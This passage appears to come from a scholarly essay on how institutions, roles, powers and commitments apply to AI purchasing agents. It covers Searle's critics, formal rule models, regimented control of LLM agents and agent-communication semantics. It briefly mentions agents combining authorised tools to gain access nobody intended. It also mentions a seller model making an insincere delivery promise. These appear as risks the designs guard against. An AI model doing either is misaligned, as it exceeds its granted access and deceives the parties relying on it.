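In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks give a second version of the derivation, which does not use the word "right". Two peoples, whom they call the Nuer and the Dinka, graze cattle on opposite sides of a river. When the river dries up, each people keeps to its own side of the old bed to avoid a fight. The base rule is that land north of the river is the Nuer's property\*. The status rule is that if land is the Nuer's property\*, only the Nuer graze it. Apart from the term "property\*", both rules describe only places, peoples and conduct.

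### Searle's reply

Searle objects to the move from the first step to the second. The strategies prescribe whether each player uses the land, but an owner doesn't have to do anything with it. She can leave her field empty all year and still own it. Searle asks "how did that 'right' get in there?" because nothing in the strategies entails a right.

He also argues that no set of regulative rules could replace a constitutive one. By definition, he says, regulative rules apply to behaviour that already exists, while a constitutive rule creates a fact at a new level. People can occupy a field without any institution, but owning it requires one, and a rule about occupation alone could never produce ownership.

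Searle's argument from promises concerns equilibrium more directly. Leaving legal enforcement aside, he drives on the right only because everyone else does. Promises are different, he argues, because he would still have to keep his if most people broke theirs. He grants that the institution of promising would disappear if everybody broke every promise.

Searle finds the land example unrealistic, too. The closest American precedent he can think of is the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave people ownership of 160 acres if they occupied the land, built a house and farmed it for five years. The federal government created and enforced this rule, and people cheated on a large scale. Members of one family claimed adjacent plots and ran them as a single large farm. He thinks "first come, first served" is a better rule for seats on a bus.

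Hindriks and Guala answered him and their other critics in *Understanding institutions* (2015). They maintain that simple rules of precedence and sophisticated institutions such as property lie on a continuum. They also want their account to be compatible with different theories of what makes rules binding.

### Which steps hold

Searle is correct about the second step. A description of what two players do, and of why neither gains by doing otherwise, doesn't entail that either of them has a right. The version with the Nuer and the Dinka avoids his objection by leaving rights out, but that means its "property\*" isn't a right. If one Dinka herder grazed his cattle north of the river bed, it would no longer be true that only the Nuer graze there. A right still exists after someone violates it, and the violation gives its holder grounds for complaint.

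Guala and Hindriks think expectations are not enough, so they add permissions and prohibitions. For example, the Nuer may graze the northern land and the Dinka may not. Guala and Hindriks treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and represent the force of a prohibition by subtracting an amount, δ, from the payoff of anyone who breaks the rule. This amount could represent a sanction or the person's own discomfort. In their example of a prisoner's dilemma, the rule is to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. Once δ is at least one unit, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although mutual betrayal remains one too.

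Describing a rule by the expectations it creates is a useful way to model why people comply. If the buyer agent could save $300 by skipping review, an expected penalty of $500 would make it worth asking for approval. But a permitted act and a violation can cost the same. A $500 fee for express delivery and a $500 fine for skipping review reduce the firm's payoff by the same amount, even though the firm had a right to order express delivery but not to skip review.

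Powers fit this scheme even less well. A power is more than the absence of a prohibition. Even if nobody had forbidden the broker to approve the order, its message would have no effect. Someone could restate the reviewer's power as a conditional duty, under which the firm must pay if the listed reviewer approves. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it starts with a rule about duties and cannot explain how conduct creates them.

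Guala and Hindriks don't claim to show that. They use the costs to represent the force of rules formally, and stay neutral about where that force comes from.

The later steps are sound. If the original rule already contains a right or a duty, splitting it in two and rejoining the halves doesn't change its content. Searle's argument about levels doesn't undermine this, because it depends on his definition of regulative rules as rules for behaviour that exists independently of them. A rule that grants a right on the basis of first occupation has the same effect as a counts-as rule, whatever we call it. Hindriks and Guala have therefore reduced counts-as rules to "if X, then Y" rules about rights and duties, but not to patterns of conduct and expectation.

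Even if the reduction were complete, the agents' expectations would not suffice, because every conditional rule has a condition and people can be wrong about whether it is met. Two farmers may agree, wrongly, about which of them reached a field first. Under Hindriks and Guala's rule, the one who actually got there first has the right to the field, although neither of them knows it. In the firm's rule, the condition is that the register lists the reviewer, so someone can accept Hindriks and Guala's whole theory and still hold that the approval at 12:05 was invalid.

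Other participants in the debate doubted that one theory should serve every purpose. Hindriks and Guala class the economist Robert Sugden's earlier work among the equilibrium theories. Sugden defends his approach as suitable for explaining conventions but concedes that it may not be a theory of institutions. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, argues that defining institutions is a different task from understanding or analysing them, and that behavioural outcomes such as equilibria are usually a poor basis for a definition. On this view, an equilibrium can explain why the firm's review procedure lasts even if the procedure does not consist of that equilibrium.

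### The watchdog

At 12:05 the agents are wrong about a single act, but people can also be wrong about whether an institution exists. Stotts (2026), in *A Behavioral Theory of Social Institutions*, imagines a league for a high-contact sport in which serious injuries are common. Its leaders announce a "watchdog" institution in which a physician will attend each game and stop play whenever a serious injury seems likely. Nobody assigns any physicians, and no game ever stops, but the spectators and the leaders assume the physicians are at work. Stotts concludes that the watchdog doesn't exist, despite the shared belief that it does.

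Expectations in the two leagues do not quite match. In a league with a real watchdog, the physician at each game would know that she was there, but no physician in Stotts's league has that belief. The example still shows that widespread belief in an institution isn't enough to create one. Hindriks and Guala could agree, since they require rules that people follow. The example is a stronger objection to the idea that an institution exists whenever people collectively accept that it does than to their account.

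A firm could easily end up with a watchdog of this kind. It might announce that a reviewer agent checks every order above $5,000 and then never connect the agent to the purchasing software. Staff and suppliers would expect the agent to review those orders, but it would review none of them.

Stotts expects this to be the most controversial of her cases. Hindriks has argued elsewhere that an institution can exist without being instantiated, as the papacy does between popes. Stotts replies that the papacy is an institution with one role temporarily empty, whereas nobody ever filled any of the watchdog's roles. The firm with the disconnected reviewer is closer to the papacy, because the rest of its purchasing department is working.

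In Stotts's own theory, an institution consists of individuals and their behaviour, provided that the behaviour falls into roles and meets three conditions. First, the occupants copy some of their behaviour from earlier occupants or from their own past conduct in the role. Second, at least one role has passed from one occupant to another. Third, the roles together promote some result that a different, equally accessible arrangement could also have promoted. Beliefs and intentions help cause the behaviour but are not part of what makes the institution exist. Stotts accepts that machines without consciousness could in principle have an institution, if they could copy each other and met the other conditions.

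This theory might not support the verdict in the noon case. According to Stotts, whether an agent holds a role depends on all the behaviour within the institution over a period of time. At 12:05 the reviewer is still checking orders, and the other agents are still responding as they did that morning. One could infer that it still holds the role, whatever the register shows.

Another of Stotts's examples is close to this problem but doesn't settle it. After a contested election, half of a country's citizens believe that candidate B won. Stotts concludes that candidate A is the leader, because the electoral process selected A and A goes on to do the leader's work. The official process and everyday practice agree in this example, but they diverge in the noon case.

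A behavioural theorist could reply that the employee's entry is behaviour too, and so is whatever the auditors do about the order next month. The reviewer's status at 12:05 would then depend partly on later events, which is awkward for a supplier that has to decide whether to ship today. Stotts also places laws outside the scope of her theory, so it may explain what makes up a working review system without establishing whether a particular approval binds the firm.

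### Including the officials

A defender of expectations has a better reply to the noon case: the five agents are only some of the participants. The employee who made the entry knows about it, and the institution also includes auditors, judges and anyone else who reads the register. A full description would cover their expectations and what each of them would do if asked. If asked, an auditor would accept the approval at 11:55 and reject the one at 12:05, so the two versions of the day do differ in expectations.

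This reply also helps with the case of a 65 mph speed limit that police enforce only at around 75. Hindriks and Guala say that any theory of institutions has to preserve the fact that the codified limit is 65. The habits of drivers and traffic police don't reveal that number, but a judge would presumably give it if asked for the legal limit.

Even if we accept the reply, the expectations of the deployed agents are not enough. A firm could log everything its agents and their trading partners believed about one another and still be unable to tell a valid approval from an invalid one.

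The extended description also depends heavily on the words "if asked". Suppose a finance director set the reviewer's authority months ago to expire automatically at noon, and has since left the firm and forgotten about it. Nobody's beliefs differ between 11:55 and 12:05. The auditor's general disposition doesn't change either, since at both times she would look up the register and follow it. Her answers about the two approvals would differ only because the register's contents changed at noon. The extended description gets the right result by bringing in the register through her hypothetical answer.

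Officials also make mistakes. If the auditor's screen showed times in a neighbouring time zone, she might read 12:05 as 11:05 and accept the approval. If an approval were valid whenever she would say it was, she could not be wrong. The defender can stipulate that the auditor reads the register correctly and applies the rules properly, but only the register and the rules determine what counts as doing so.

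Some institutions give effect even to a mistaken decision. The firm might have a rule that its audit committee's rulings on which orders it pays for are final. A mistaken ruling could then create a duty to pay, but it would do so because of that rule. The committee members can't settle the case by predicting their own votes. They need some other basis, and the obvious one is the rules and the register.

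Expectations are still essential. The register settles who is reviewer only because the finance department, the auditors and the courts treat it as decisive. If all of them ignored it for years, it would stop having any effect, like the French law on trousers. This fits Searle's remarks that one person's promise binds her whatever others do, but the institution of promising needs enough people to keep their promises. Shared expectations can keep a system of rules and records in force, and the system then settles individual cases, including some that everyone involved gets wrong.

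### Three claims about what suffices

"Expectations are enough" can thus mean that the deployed agents' expectations suffice, that everyone's do, including officials', or that expectations suffice only together with the rules and records they refer to. The third version is no longer the original claim. How well each version works depends on the purpose of the description.

| What the description includes | Predicting behaviour | Explaining stability | Deciding validity |
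|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' expectations | Good until someone outside the group intervenes | Good for simple conventions, incomplete for review | Fails in the noon case |
| Everyone's expectations, officials included | Good, disputes included | Strongest on why people keep to the rules | Right only when officials would read the rules and records correctly |
| Expectations, rules and records | Also shows which acts an audit is likely to reject | Also explains how the system survives a complete change of occupants | Works where the rules are clear |

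Someone who knew only the agents' expectations would correctly predict that the buyer will order and the supplier will ship at 12:05, just as at 11:55. But that person would not predict that an auditor will find the entry at the end of the month and the firm will withhold the $18,000. Someone who also knew the auditor's habits could predict that she will check, and the register would show which orders she will probably reject.

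Simple conventions, such as the date format or the broker's coin, stay stable without officials. But explaining why orders keep going to review may require knowing what the finance department would do about an unapproved order. Rules and records matter more when many occupants change at once. If the firm replaced all its agents and most of its finance staff over one weekend, the newcomers would have no shared history to draw on, but they could still learn from the register who may approve orders and from the order book which suppliers the firm owes.

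Only the third description is adequate for questions of validity, and even that has limits. Suppose the reviewer had written at 11:58 that it approved the order provided the seller confirmed a three-year warranty, and the confirmation had arrived at 12:03. The firm's rules require the reviewer to be on the register when it sends an approval, but they don't cover approvals that depend on a later event. Everyone could agree on the times, the messages and the wording of the rules and still disagree about whether the firm had approved the order. The order might have no settled status until someone with the power to interpret the rules made a decision.

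## Formal models of roles, powers and records

In the noon case, the five agents' beliefs alone did not determine whether the firm had approved the laptop order. A formal model has to add the rules, the current register entries and a procedure for working out what each event changes. It should also keep these separate from the agents, because the firm may replace the AI model behind its buyer agent without changing its approval rules.

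### Nine entries for an institution

Gurney and Morstatter propose a structured record with nine entries. Each answers a question about the institution without describing how any occupant thinks.

| Entry | What it settles | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Which positions exist, and who occupies them when | The register lists who holds the reviewer's role |
| Rights | Who has which claims, duties, liberties and powers | The reviewer can approve an order and the broker can't |
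| Allocation | What decides who gets what, who can make it binding, and where discretion remains | The buyer chooses among offers of up to $20,000 |
| Information | What reaches whom, by which route and with what force | A seller's offer binds its supplier if the buyer accepts |
| Time | Order, deadlines, duration and expiry | Approval must come before the order |
| State | Which institutional facts persist, change or disappear | An approved order stays approved when the reviewer changes |
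| Process | Who can start, block, check, contest or complete a change | An auditor can contest an approval |
| Value | Which units the institution compares and settles in | Dollars |
| External recognition | How other institutions recognise, limit or override this one | A court can order the firm to pay |

The information entry includes force because the same words can have different effects. The buyer can accept "20 laptops, $18,000" when a seller sends it as an offer, but not when the broker repeats it as a rumour about last week's prices.

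Comparing records shows how closely two institutions are related. A sealed-bid auction and an open-outcry auction can use the same rule to choose the winner and differ only in what the bidders know about each other's bids. Barter becomes a sale once the parties settle in a common unit of value. Gurney and Morstatter therefore treat familiar names as labels for regions in a much larger space. They suspect that some of the unnamed regions would suit software, because its skills can be copied, while an employer has never been able to copy an employee's skills without hiring another person.

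In their equation for a run, B = Run(L, C, Π, ξ), L is the record. L alone is enough to check whether the rules are coherent. If the reviewer needed an order number before approving a large order and the system issued numbers only after approval, no large order could go through, whoever held the roles. Adding the capacities, C, shows whether the available agents could carry out the rules. A two-second deadline for review is coherent, but a reviewer agent that takes a minute can't meet it. Predicting the behaviour, B, also requires the occupants' beliefs and aims, Π, and chance, ξ. One can then judge the behaviour by a chosen standard, such as the price the firm pays.

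### One copy under three sets of rules

Gurney and Morstatter test this separation in a simulation of copied planning programs, in which 64 tasks left identical technical logs under three institutions. They wrote each institution's record before the run and loaded it into the same underlying program. The three records differ mainly in positions and rights. They share an allocation rule and a unit of credit, and none has links to outside institutions.

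Two of the versions recognise each copy as a separate participant. In one, the copy is a new supplier and starts with no obligations. In the other, it is a successor that takes on the original provider's standing commitment, but not its account balance or later history.

A program checked the event log against statements that each institution was supposed to satisfy. For example, no temporary executor under the licensing rules should ever hold an account, and each task given to a provider and its successor should create exactly one shared duty. The statements held, which shows that the record can represent these distinctions and that software can apply them.

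Some of the distinctions had no effect in the simulation. Every original provider started with an empty account, so it made no difference that successors don't inherit balances. Gurney and Morstatter also say that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives, equilibrium or realism. It can't show, for instance, whether providers would make more copies of themselves if each copy could earn its own income.

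They drew the nine entries from institutions that people have already named and studied, and they expect the entries to need revision. In a limited search of service contracts, licensing, corporate succession and similar arrangements, they found no complete counterpart to the succession version, though its parts resemble arrangements in existing law.

A firm that starts a second copy of its buyer agent to search faster faces the same choice. If the copy is a new buyer with its own mandate, the two can commit $40,000 in total. If it is extra capacity within one buyer's role, they share the original $20,000. Both copies run the same program with the same instructions in either case, so someone has to specify in the rules whether the copy counts as a new buyer.

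### Earlier languages for institutions

Computer scientists were writing rules for software agents long before language models. In the 2000s, one group developed *electronic institutions*. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes these as fixing what agents may and may not do, and under what circumstances. A designer specifies the rules in a graphical language called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI, introduced in *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004), runs the institution. AMELI can interpret any specification written for it, so the same software can run an auction or a purchasing department.

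Each agent communicates with the institution through a *governor*, a piece of software that keeps a copy of the institution's current state and passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that point. If the broker tried to approve the laptop order, its governor would stop the message, whatever persona the broker's instructions gave it. The operator doesn't need to inspect or reprogram the agents, which is useful when they belong to other firms. But a governor can't stop anything that bypasses it, such as a secret payment from a seller to the broker.

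*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) compares several languages for describing organisations, including Moise+ and OperA. In Moise+, a designer specifies roles, the dependencies between them and the norms that apply. Agents join through an interface that forces them to comply. OperA adds scenes in which agents interact, and landmarks that the organisation should reach. A purchasing department could set "approved order" as a landmark and leave the agents to work out how to reach it.

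According to King, neither language has counts-as rules. A designer could use either language to state that the reviewer must check every order above $5,000, but would need to extend it to state that a certain message from the reviewer counts as approval of an order. King builds on a third language, InstAL, which has such rules. The user supplies a sequence of observable events, and the software works out which institutional facts hold after each one. InstAL also represents permission and power separately, so it can express that a buyer who orders from the wrong supplier has broken an instruction but still bound the firm to the purchase.

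In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a logic of what they called *institutionalised power*. Someone who raises a hand at an auction may or may not succeed in making a bid, depending on whether the auction's rules give the gesture that effect. Jones and Sergot introduced a special connective, ⇒ₛ, for "counts as, in institution s". With it, the firm's approval rule becomes

(a holds the reviewer's role and a sends "approve") ⇒ₛ the order is approved.

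The subscript matters because an order can be approved in the firm's purchasing system and still have no record in the supplier's. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard also distinguish what an action causes from what it counts as. An instruction from the reviewer's program causes the network to send a message regardless of who is listed in the register, but the message counts as an approval only if its sender holds the right role.

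Political scientists needed something different, a way to break down the rules they found in laws and in the practices of communities. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom divided such statements into at most five parts:

1. the people or positions the statement applies to (the buyer);
2. a "must", "must not" or "may" (must);
3. an action or outcome (request review);
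4. the conditions (when an order exceeds $5,000);
5. an "or else" (or else lose the authority to order).

They call a statement with all five parts a rule. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the "must" is a shared strategy, such as "buyers request review when an order exceeds $5,000". The grammar can therefore describe both written rules and the conventions that equilibrium theorists study. It is less suited to describing powers, because "the reviewer may approve orders" has the same form as "the reviewer may ask questions", although only approving an order changes what the firm can owe. A later version by Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki adds a separate form for constitutive statements.

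### Power without ability, and ability without power

Marino and colleagues model what agents can do and what they have the standing to do as two separate systems, then look for mismatches between them. Their example, in which an owner consigns goods to a broker, is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. The collection's owner alleged that they got neither the money nor the goods back.

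For abilities, they use a Petri net, a diagram in which *places* hold tokens and *transitions* move them. One token stands for the goods and another for the broker's active mandate. A transition t, such as a sale, can occur only if the places it draws on contain enough tokens. When it occurs, the number of tokens in each place p changes from M(p) to

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p),

where W(p, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from p and W(t, p) is the number it puts there. A sale removes the goods token, so the broker can't sell the same goods twice. An agent has the ability to perform t if t is one of its assigned actions and the tokens currently allow it.

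The institutional side is the set I of powers and duties in force. A *policy* is a list of rules that switch powers and duties on or off when a transition occurs:

I′ = (I \ Off(t)) ∪ On(t).

Here Off(t) contains the powers and duties that t ends, and On(t) contains those it creates. For example, when the owner instructs the broker to sell, the broker acquires a duty to sell, and the sale ends that duty.

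Comparing the two sides reveals the mismatches. Marino and colleagues use the term *illegitimate ability* for the bankrupt broker's continuing ability to sell, and *ungrounded power* for the power that a broker keeps after the goods are gone. Duties can become ungrounded too. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell them, the broker still has a duty to sell but cannot fulfil it. These mismatches can arise even when everyone acts properly, because of the order in which they act.

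A power or duty can be grounded even if the agent can't yet act on it. The broker doesn't have to be able to sell now, as long as some possible sequence of events would let it sell later. This requirement is weak because the sequence may depend on other people and may never occur.

Changing the policy cannot remove an ability, since the policy only switches powers and duties on and off. If the finance employee removes the reviewer from the register but leaves its login working, the reviewer can still send approvals until someone changes the software. An ungrounded power, by contrast, needs a rule that ends it. In the consignment example, Marino and colleagues add a rule that a sale ends the broker's power to sell. They also change the net so that bankruptcy uses up the mandate token, which makes later sales impossible.

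Giving the bankrupt broker the power to sell would also remove the mismatch, but Marino and colleagues rule this out unless there is an independent reason for it, because otherwise the rules would authorise whatever the software allowed. They cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a warning that agents can combine tools they are authorised to use and gain access that the designers never intended. A repaired design must also still be able to reach its intended outcomes, because shutting the whole system down would remove every mismatch too. In the consignment, these outcomes are a sale, a termination by the owner and a seizure by the creditor.

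The model does not settle the noon case on its own. It applies the policy's changes whether or not the agent had the power to act, and uses power only to classify the act as legitimate or illegitimate. An approval at 12:05 would therefore put "order approved" into the record along with a warning. The buying firm's rule is stricter and needs a condition:

I′ = (I \ Off(t)) ∪ On(t) if the agent has the power to perform t; otherwise I′ = I.

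A legal system that protects suppliers who relied on appearances would need to specify further effects for acts done without power. The designer has to choose among these options, and a written policy makes the choice visible.

### The purchase as a state table

Under the stricter rule, the laptop purchase can be written as a list of events and the facts each one changes. At the start, the register lists the firm's two agents and their roles, and the buyer has $20,000 left to commit.

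| Event | Power required | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller offers 20 laptops for $18,000 until 5 p.m. | Seller's, to make offers for its supplier | Offer open; broker must pass it on | None |
| Broker passes on the offer | None | None | Broker must pass it on |
| Buyer submits the order for review | Buyer's, to start a review | Order awaiting review; reviewer must check it | None |
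| Reviewer approves | Reviewer's, to approve orders | Order approved | Order awaiting review; reviewer must check it |
| Buyer places the order | Buyer's, to bind the firm within its limit, with approval above $5,000 | Supplier owes 20 laptops; firm will owe $18,000 on delivery; buyer has $2,000 left | Offer open; buyer has $20,000 left |
| Supplier delivers | None | Firm owes $18,000 now | Supplier owes 20 laptops; firm will owe $18,000 on delivery |
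| Finance department pays | Finance department's, to release money | Order paid | Firm owes $18,000 now |

This table shows that the buyer needs a power to start a review as well as a power to place orders, because submitting an order creates a duty for the reviewer. A job description could easily omit the power to start a review, but without it, a reviewer that ignored the request would have done nothing wrong.

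The noon case adds one row to the table, in which the finance employee removes the fact that the agent holds the reviewer's role. If this row comes after the approval, the other rows are unaffected. If it comes before, the approval adds and removes no facts, so the buyer lacks the approval it needs to bind the firm. The later rows then create no debt, although the laptops may still arrive.

Each debt in the table is also a claim held by the other party. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno explain this pairing using the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A duty always corresponds to someone else's claim, and a power to someone else's *liability*, meaning that the power's holder can change that person's legal position. Boer and Sileno compare the scheme to a board game in which moving one piece also moves its partner.

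Boer and Sileno also distinguish between declaring a fact official and writing it into a lasting record. The finance employee does both with one entry. In another firm, a committee might withdraw the reviewer's authority on Monday and a clerk might update the register on Wednesday. The state table would then need a row for each act, and the firm would have to decide which act ends the reviewer's power in order to determine whether an approval sent on Tuesday is valid.

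### Making a breach impossible, or punishing it

A firm can apply its rules through *regimentation*, which makes a forbidden act impossible, or *enforcement*, which leaves the act possible but detects and penalizes it. In King's example, a railway can install barriers that open only for passengers with tickets, or let everyone board and fine those without. The fine may need another rule to back it up, such as one that has the guard remove passengers who refuse to pay.

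*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents a design for regimentation that addresses a problem also affecting copies of a buyer agent. Suppose a system has $100,000 to spend, and each agent sees only its own part of the record. If one agent spends $45,000 and another spends $60,000, each purchase looks affordable, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000.

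In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes to the record. A central component called the meta-agent has access to the whole record and is the only component that can change it. The meta-agent, which isn't a language model, checks each proposal against a list of *invariants*, conditions that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most $100,000", and rejects any proposal that would break one. It also writes every decision into a ledger from which nothing is deleted.

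Sterling proves that no sequence of proposals, however mistaken or malicious, can lead to a state that violates the invariants. The proof is about a mathematical description of the design, and real software has bugs, so Sterling recommends a separate layer of monitoring. The proof also holds whether or not the invariants are sensible. If someone enters a limit of $10,000 instead of the intended $100,000, the system will enforce the $10,000 limit.

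Rules that nobody wrote with the current situation in mind are harder to deal with. Suppose an outage disables the reviewer agent at 4:30 p.m. The $18,000 offer expires at 5 p.m., the only other offer is above the buyer's limit, and the new staff who need the laptops start on Monday. The firm has no rule for outages. What happens if the buyer tries to order at 4:50 depends on how the firm has set up the review:

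| The firm's arrangement | The unreviewed order at 4:50 |
|---|---|
| Software rejects unapproved orders | The order never reaches the supplier, and the offer expires |
| Approval is a condition of the buyer's power | The order reaches the supplier but creates no debt unless the firm later ratifies it |
| Review is only a duty, with a penalty for skipping it | The firm owes $18,000 on delivery, and can penalise the breach or excuse it |

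King's argument for enforcement rests on cases like that of a driver who may have a good reason to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A car that physically can't go faster takes that choice away. In the laptop purchase, enforcement helps only if review is a duty. If the buyer instead lacks the power to order without approval, waiving a penalty does not make the order valid. Someone else has to have the power to ratify it.

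Enforcement also has a weakness with software, because a penalty can influence the buyer agent directly only if the agent's input or training reflects it. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on the people who configure the agent to respond to the penalty.

Regimented systems can also allow exceptions by referring them to a person. Sterling describes a version with a queue for human decisions, where the person in charge can approve changes that break an invariant. The laptop order could then go through if the software sent it to the queue and someone reviewed it within ten minutes. But if the designer had made the software reject any order that lacked an approval, the laptop order would never reach the queue.

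Boer and Sileno think no design can remove this difficulty. Engineers usually judge a system by its performance on the cases they expect, while courts deal with the case in which someone complains. Institutions exist partly to handle what nobody could foresee, so someone will always have to interpret the rules after the fact. Boer and Sileno conclude that anyone who automates an institutional function must say how a challenge to its decisions will reach a party with the power to revise them. If the supplier learns from the software that its order was invalid, the supplier needs a way to reach a person in the finance department.

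The two approaches suit different rules. A cap on total spending is precise, and overspending may be hard to reverse, so regimentation is a reasonable choice. A ban on changing suppliers mid-project will have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, so a firm would probably do better to log breaches and ask for reasons.

### What a model costs and what it leaves open

Even a narrow subject takes expert work to model formally. One of Sterling's applications checks whether a public health programme in Arizona will pay for a drug test. A patient who has abstained for at least 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days. A patient who has abstained for 30 days or less can have one every seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March, a simpler test detects opioids and the clinic orders a detailed test to confirm the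 result. The programme won't pay, because the simpler test's result has moved the patient into the second group and the last detailed test was only three days earlier. A biller using the record from 25 March would have expected payment.

The model has to combine laboratory orders, past claims and the patient's clinical status. In Sterling's method, a human expert first describes the subject in a standard vocabulary, and a language model then derives the roles and invariants. The expert can check them by following a patient through each stage and looking for changes that should be impossible but that no invariant blocks. A person still decides how to treat a relapse, as the programme's rules require.

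Agents built elsewhere may not understand the model's vocabulary. In *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021) imagine a bookshop in which a transfer counts as payment. One agent's goal is to "have a book" and another's is to "get a book". If "payment" is only a label in the rules, neither agent can work out that paying would achieve its goal unless a programmer has made the connection. Cunha and colleagues propose that institutions record the purpose of each status, but they leave the implementation to future work. Agents based on language models would have little trouble with "have" and "get", but they could still misread a word like "cleared", which might mean "approved" in one firm and "ready for review" in another.

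The state table also omits many things that could matter, such as who owns the laptops in transit, which the firm would need to know if they were damaged on the way. Each addition to the table creates new combinations to check. Three events that can happen in any order produce six possible histories, and five produce 120.

Duties in ordinary language are the hardest to express formally. Some, such as "Send any order above $5,000 for review", translate almost word for word. "Pass on every offer, complete and unaltered" is harder. Software can compare the text that arrives with the text that leaves, but if the broker converts a price from euros or leaves out a logo, whether it has altered the offer depends on why the firm cares about alterations.

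King uses counts-as rules to link vague terms to concrete ones. His example is a European directive that required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications for 6 to 24 months. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair processing of personal data. In King's reconstruction, storing such data counts as storing personal data, and storing personal data without consent counts as unfair processing. A program can then detect the conflict between the directive and the charter.

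The example also shows how much such a translation can lose. When the European Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014, it asked whether the interference with privacy was proportionate to the aim of fighting serious crime. Answering that question requires weighing privacy against that aim, which King's two rules do not represent. A modeller could add "retention for more than six months counts as disproportionate", but that would be a new rule that the court never adopted.

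The firm faces a smaller version of the problem if it tells its buyer to avoid "unreasonable delay". It could define any delay of more than two days as unreasonable, which would be easy to check but would rule out a three-day wait that saved $4,000. It could also leave the term undefined in the model and record who decides what it means. Gurney and Morstatter's scheme allows for this, with one entry for where discretion remains and another for who can contest a result. The firm could likewise list the approval that depended on a later warranty confirmation as "disputed" in the state table, next to the finance director's power to settle it.

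## What messages between agents commit them to

The state table for the laptop purchase begins with a seller's offer, which the seller agent sends as text. The agent might write "20 laptops for $18,000, delivered by Friday" after checking the stock, or because such sentences usually come next in a sales conversation. Designers of languages for software agents have held either that a message like this expresses the sender's beliefs and intentions or that, whatever the sender believed, it creates a *commitment*, a publicly recognised obligation of one party to another.

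### Meaning as belief and intention

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) labels each message with an act such as "tell" or "ask-if". Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* defines these acts by the agents' mental states. An agent may send "tell" only if it believes the content and knows that the receiver wants an answer. An agent that sends "advertise" announces that it intends to handle messages of a certain kind, and thereby commits itself to doing so.

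In Labrou and Finin's account, forwarding an answer does not show whether a broker believes it. This suits the laptop broker, which must pass on even implausible offers. But their brokering act withholds the name of the agent that answered, and the firm needs to know which supplier made the offer.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, took a similar approach. In its standard (FIPA, 2002), an agent that sends "agree" informs the receiver that it intends to perform an action once some condition holds. The sender must believe that it has this intention, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on the matter. A seller that repeated the agreed terms to close a deal would break this rule, because the buyer already knows them. The definition also doesn't include a debt. "Cancel" has the same gap. A buyer that cancels an order reports that it no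 longer intends the seller to deliver, which leaves open whether the buyer still has to pay.

### Checking compliance from outside

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that no outsider can check whether an agent complies with definitions of this kind. Suppose a seller agent agrees to deliver the laptops and they never arrive. The agent violated FIPA's definition only if it never intended to deliver, rather than intending to and failing. The buyer can't tell which happened, because it sees the same messages and receives no laptops in both cases.

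Reading the seller's program would not settle what the seller believes. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that current theories of belief and intention do not pick out a unique set of beliefs for an agent, even when we know how it is built. Other specialists came to agree with his conclusion. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), Chopra, Artikis and colleagues disagree about much else, but they all consider FIPA's definitions unsuitable for open systems, in which different parties supply the agents.

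Language models complicate the argument, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. If the seller's reasoning read "We have no stock, but I'll promise Friday anyway", it would be good evidence of an insincere promise. Reasoning that read "We have stock and will ship" would be weaker evidence of a sincere one, because it is also the model's output and the model may act differently later. The buyer usually can't see this text, and the supplier may have switched the reasoning off.

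Singh thought that an observer might infer an agent's beliefs from its later messages and actions, but only by making strong assumptions about its design. A firm can test these assumptions on its own buyer agent but not on a supplier's agent, so his objection still holds for counterparties.

Knowing exactly what the seller agent intended would not determine what the supplier owes. If the supplier replaces the model behind the agent on Wednesday, the supplier still has to deliver by Friday, even though the new model never intended anything about this order.

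### Meaning as public commitment

Singh's alternative starts from a message's public effect. Pressing "submit" in an online shop counts as authorising a charge to the customer's credit card, whatever the customer believed or intended. Singh takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes several claims at once, and turns each claim into a commitment. When a seller promises delivery, it commits to the buyer that delivery will happen and that it intends to deliver. It also commits to their trading group that it can do what it promises.

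The claim about intention is still hard to check, but the other claims don't depend on it. Anyone at the loading bay can see whether the laptops arrived. An observer who reads the messages can also keep a list of who is committed to what, without knowing how the agents work.

Approvals fit this scheme less neatly than promises. An agent that declares something commits itself to the content being true and to having the standing to make it true by saying so. When the reviewer in the noon case sends its approval at 12:05, the second claim is false. The order is not approved, though someone may have to answer for the false claim. Counts-as rules still determine whether an approval takes effect. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, two of the contributors to Chopra and colleagues, likewise doubt that commitment alone can explain what messages mean.

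### The life of a promise

Chopra and colleagues define a commitment by its debtor, its creditor, a condition, and the content that the debtor must bring about if the condition holds. Suppose the seller agent asks for payment in advance. Its promise is then

C(supplier, firm, $18,000 paid, 20 laptops delivered by Friday).

The debtor is the supplier, because the seller agent has the power to bind it. The deadline matters because Singh's formula for a promise requires only that the promised outcome come about eventually. Without a deadline, the supplier could delay delivery for years without breaking its promise.

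| Stage | What brings it about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The seller agent sends the promise | The supplier will owe the laptops if the firm pays |
| Made unconditional | The firm pays $18,000 | The supplier owes the laptops by Friday |
| Discharged | The supplier delivers in time | The supplier owes nothing more |
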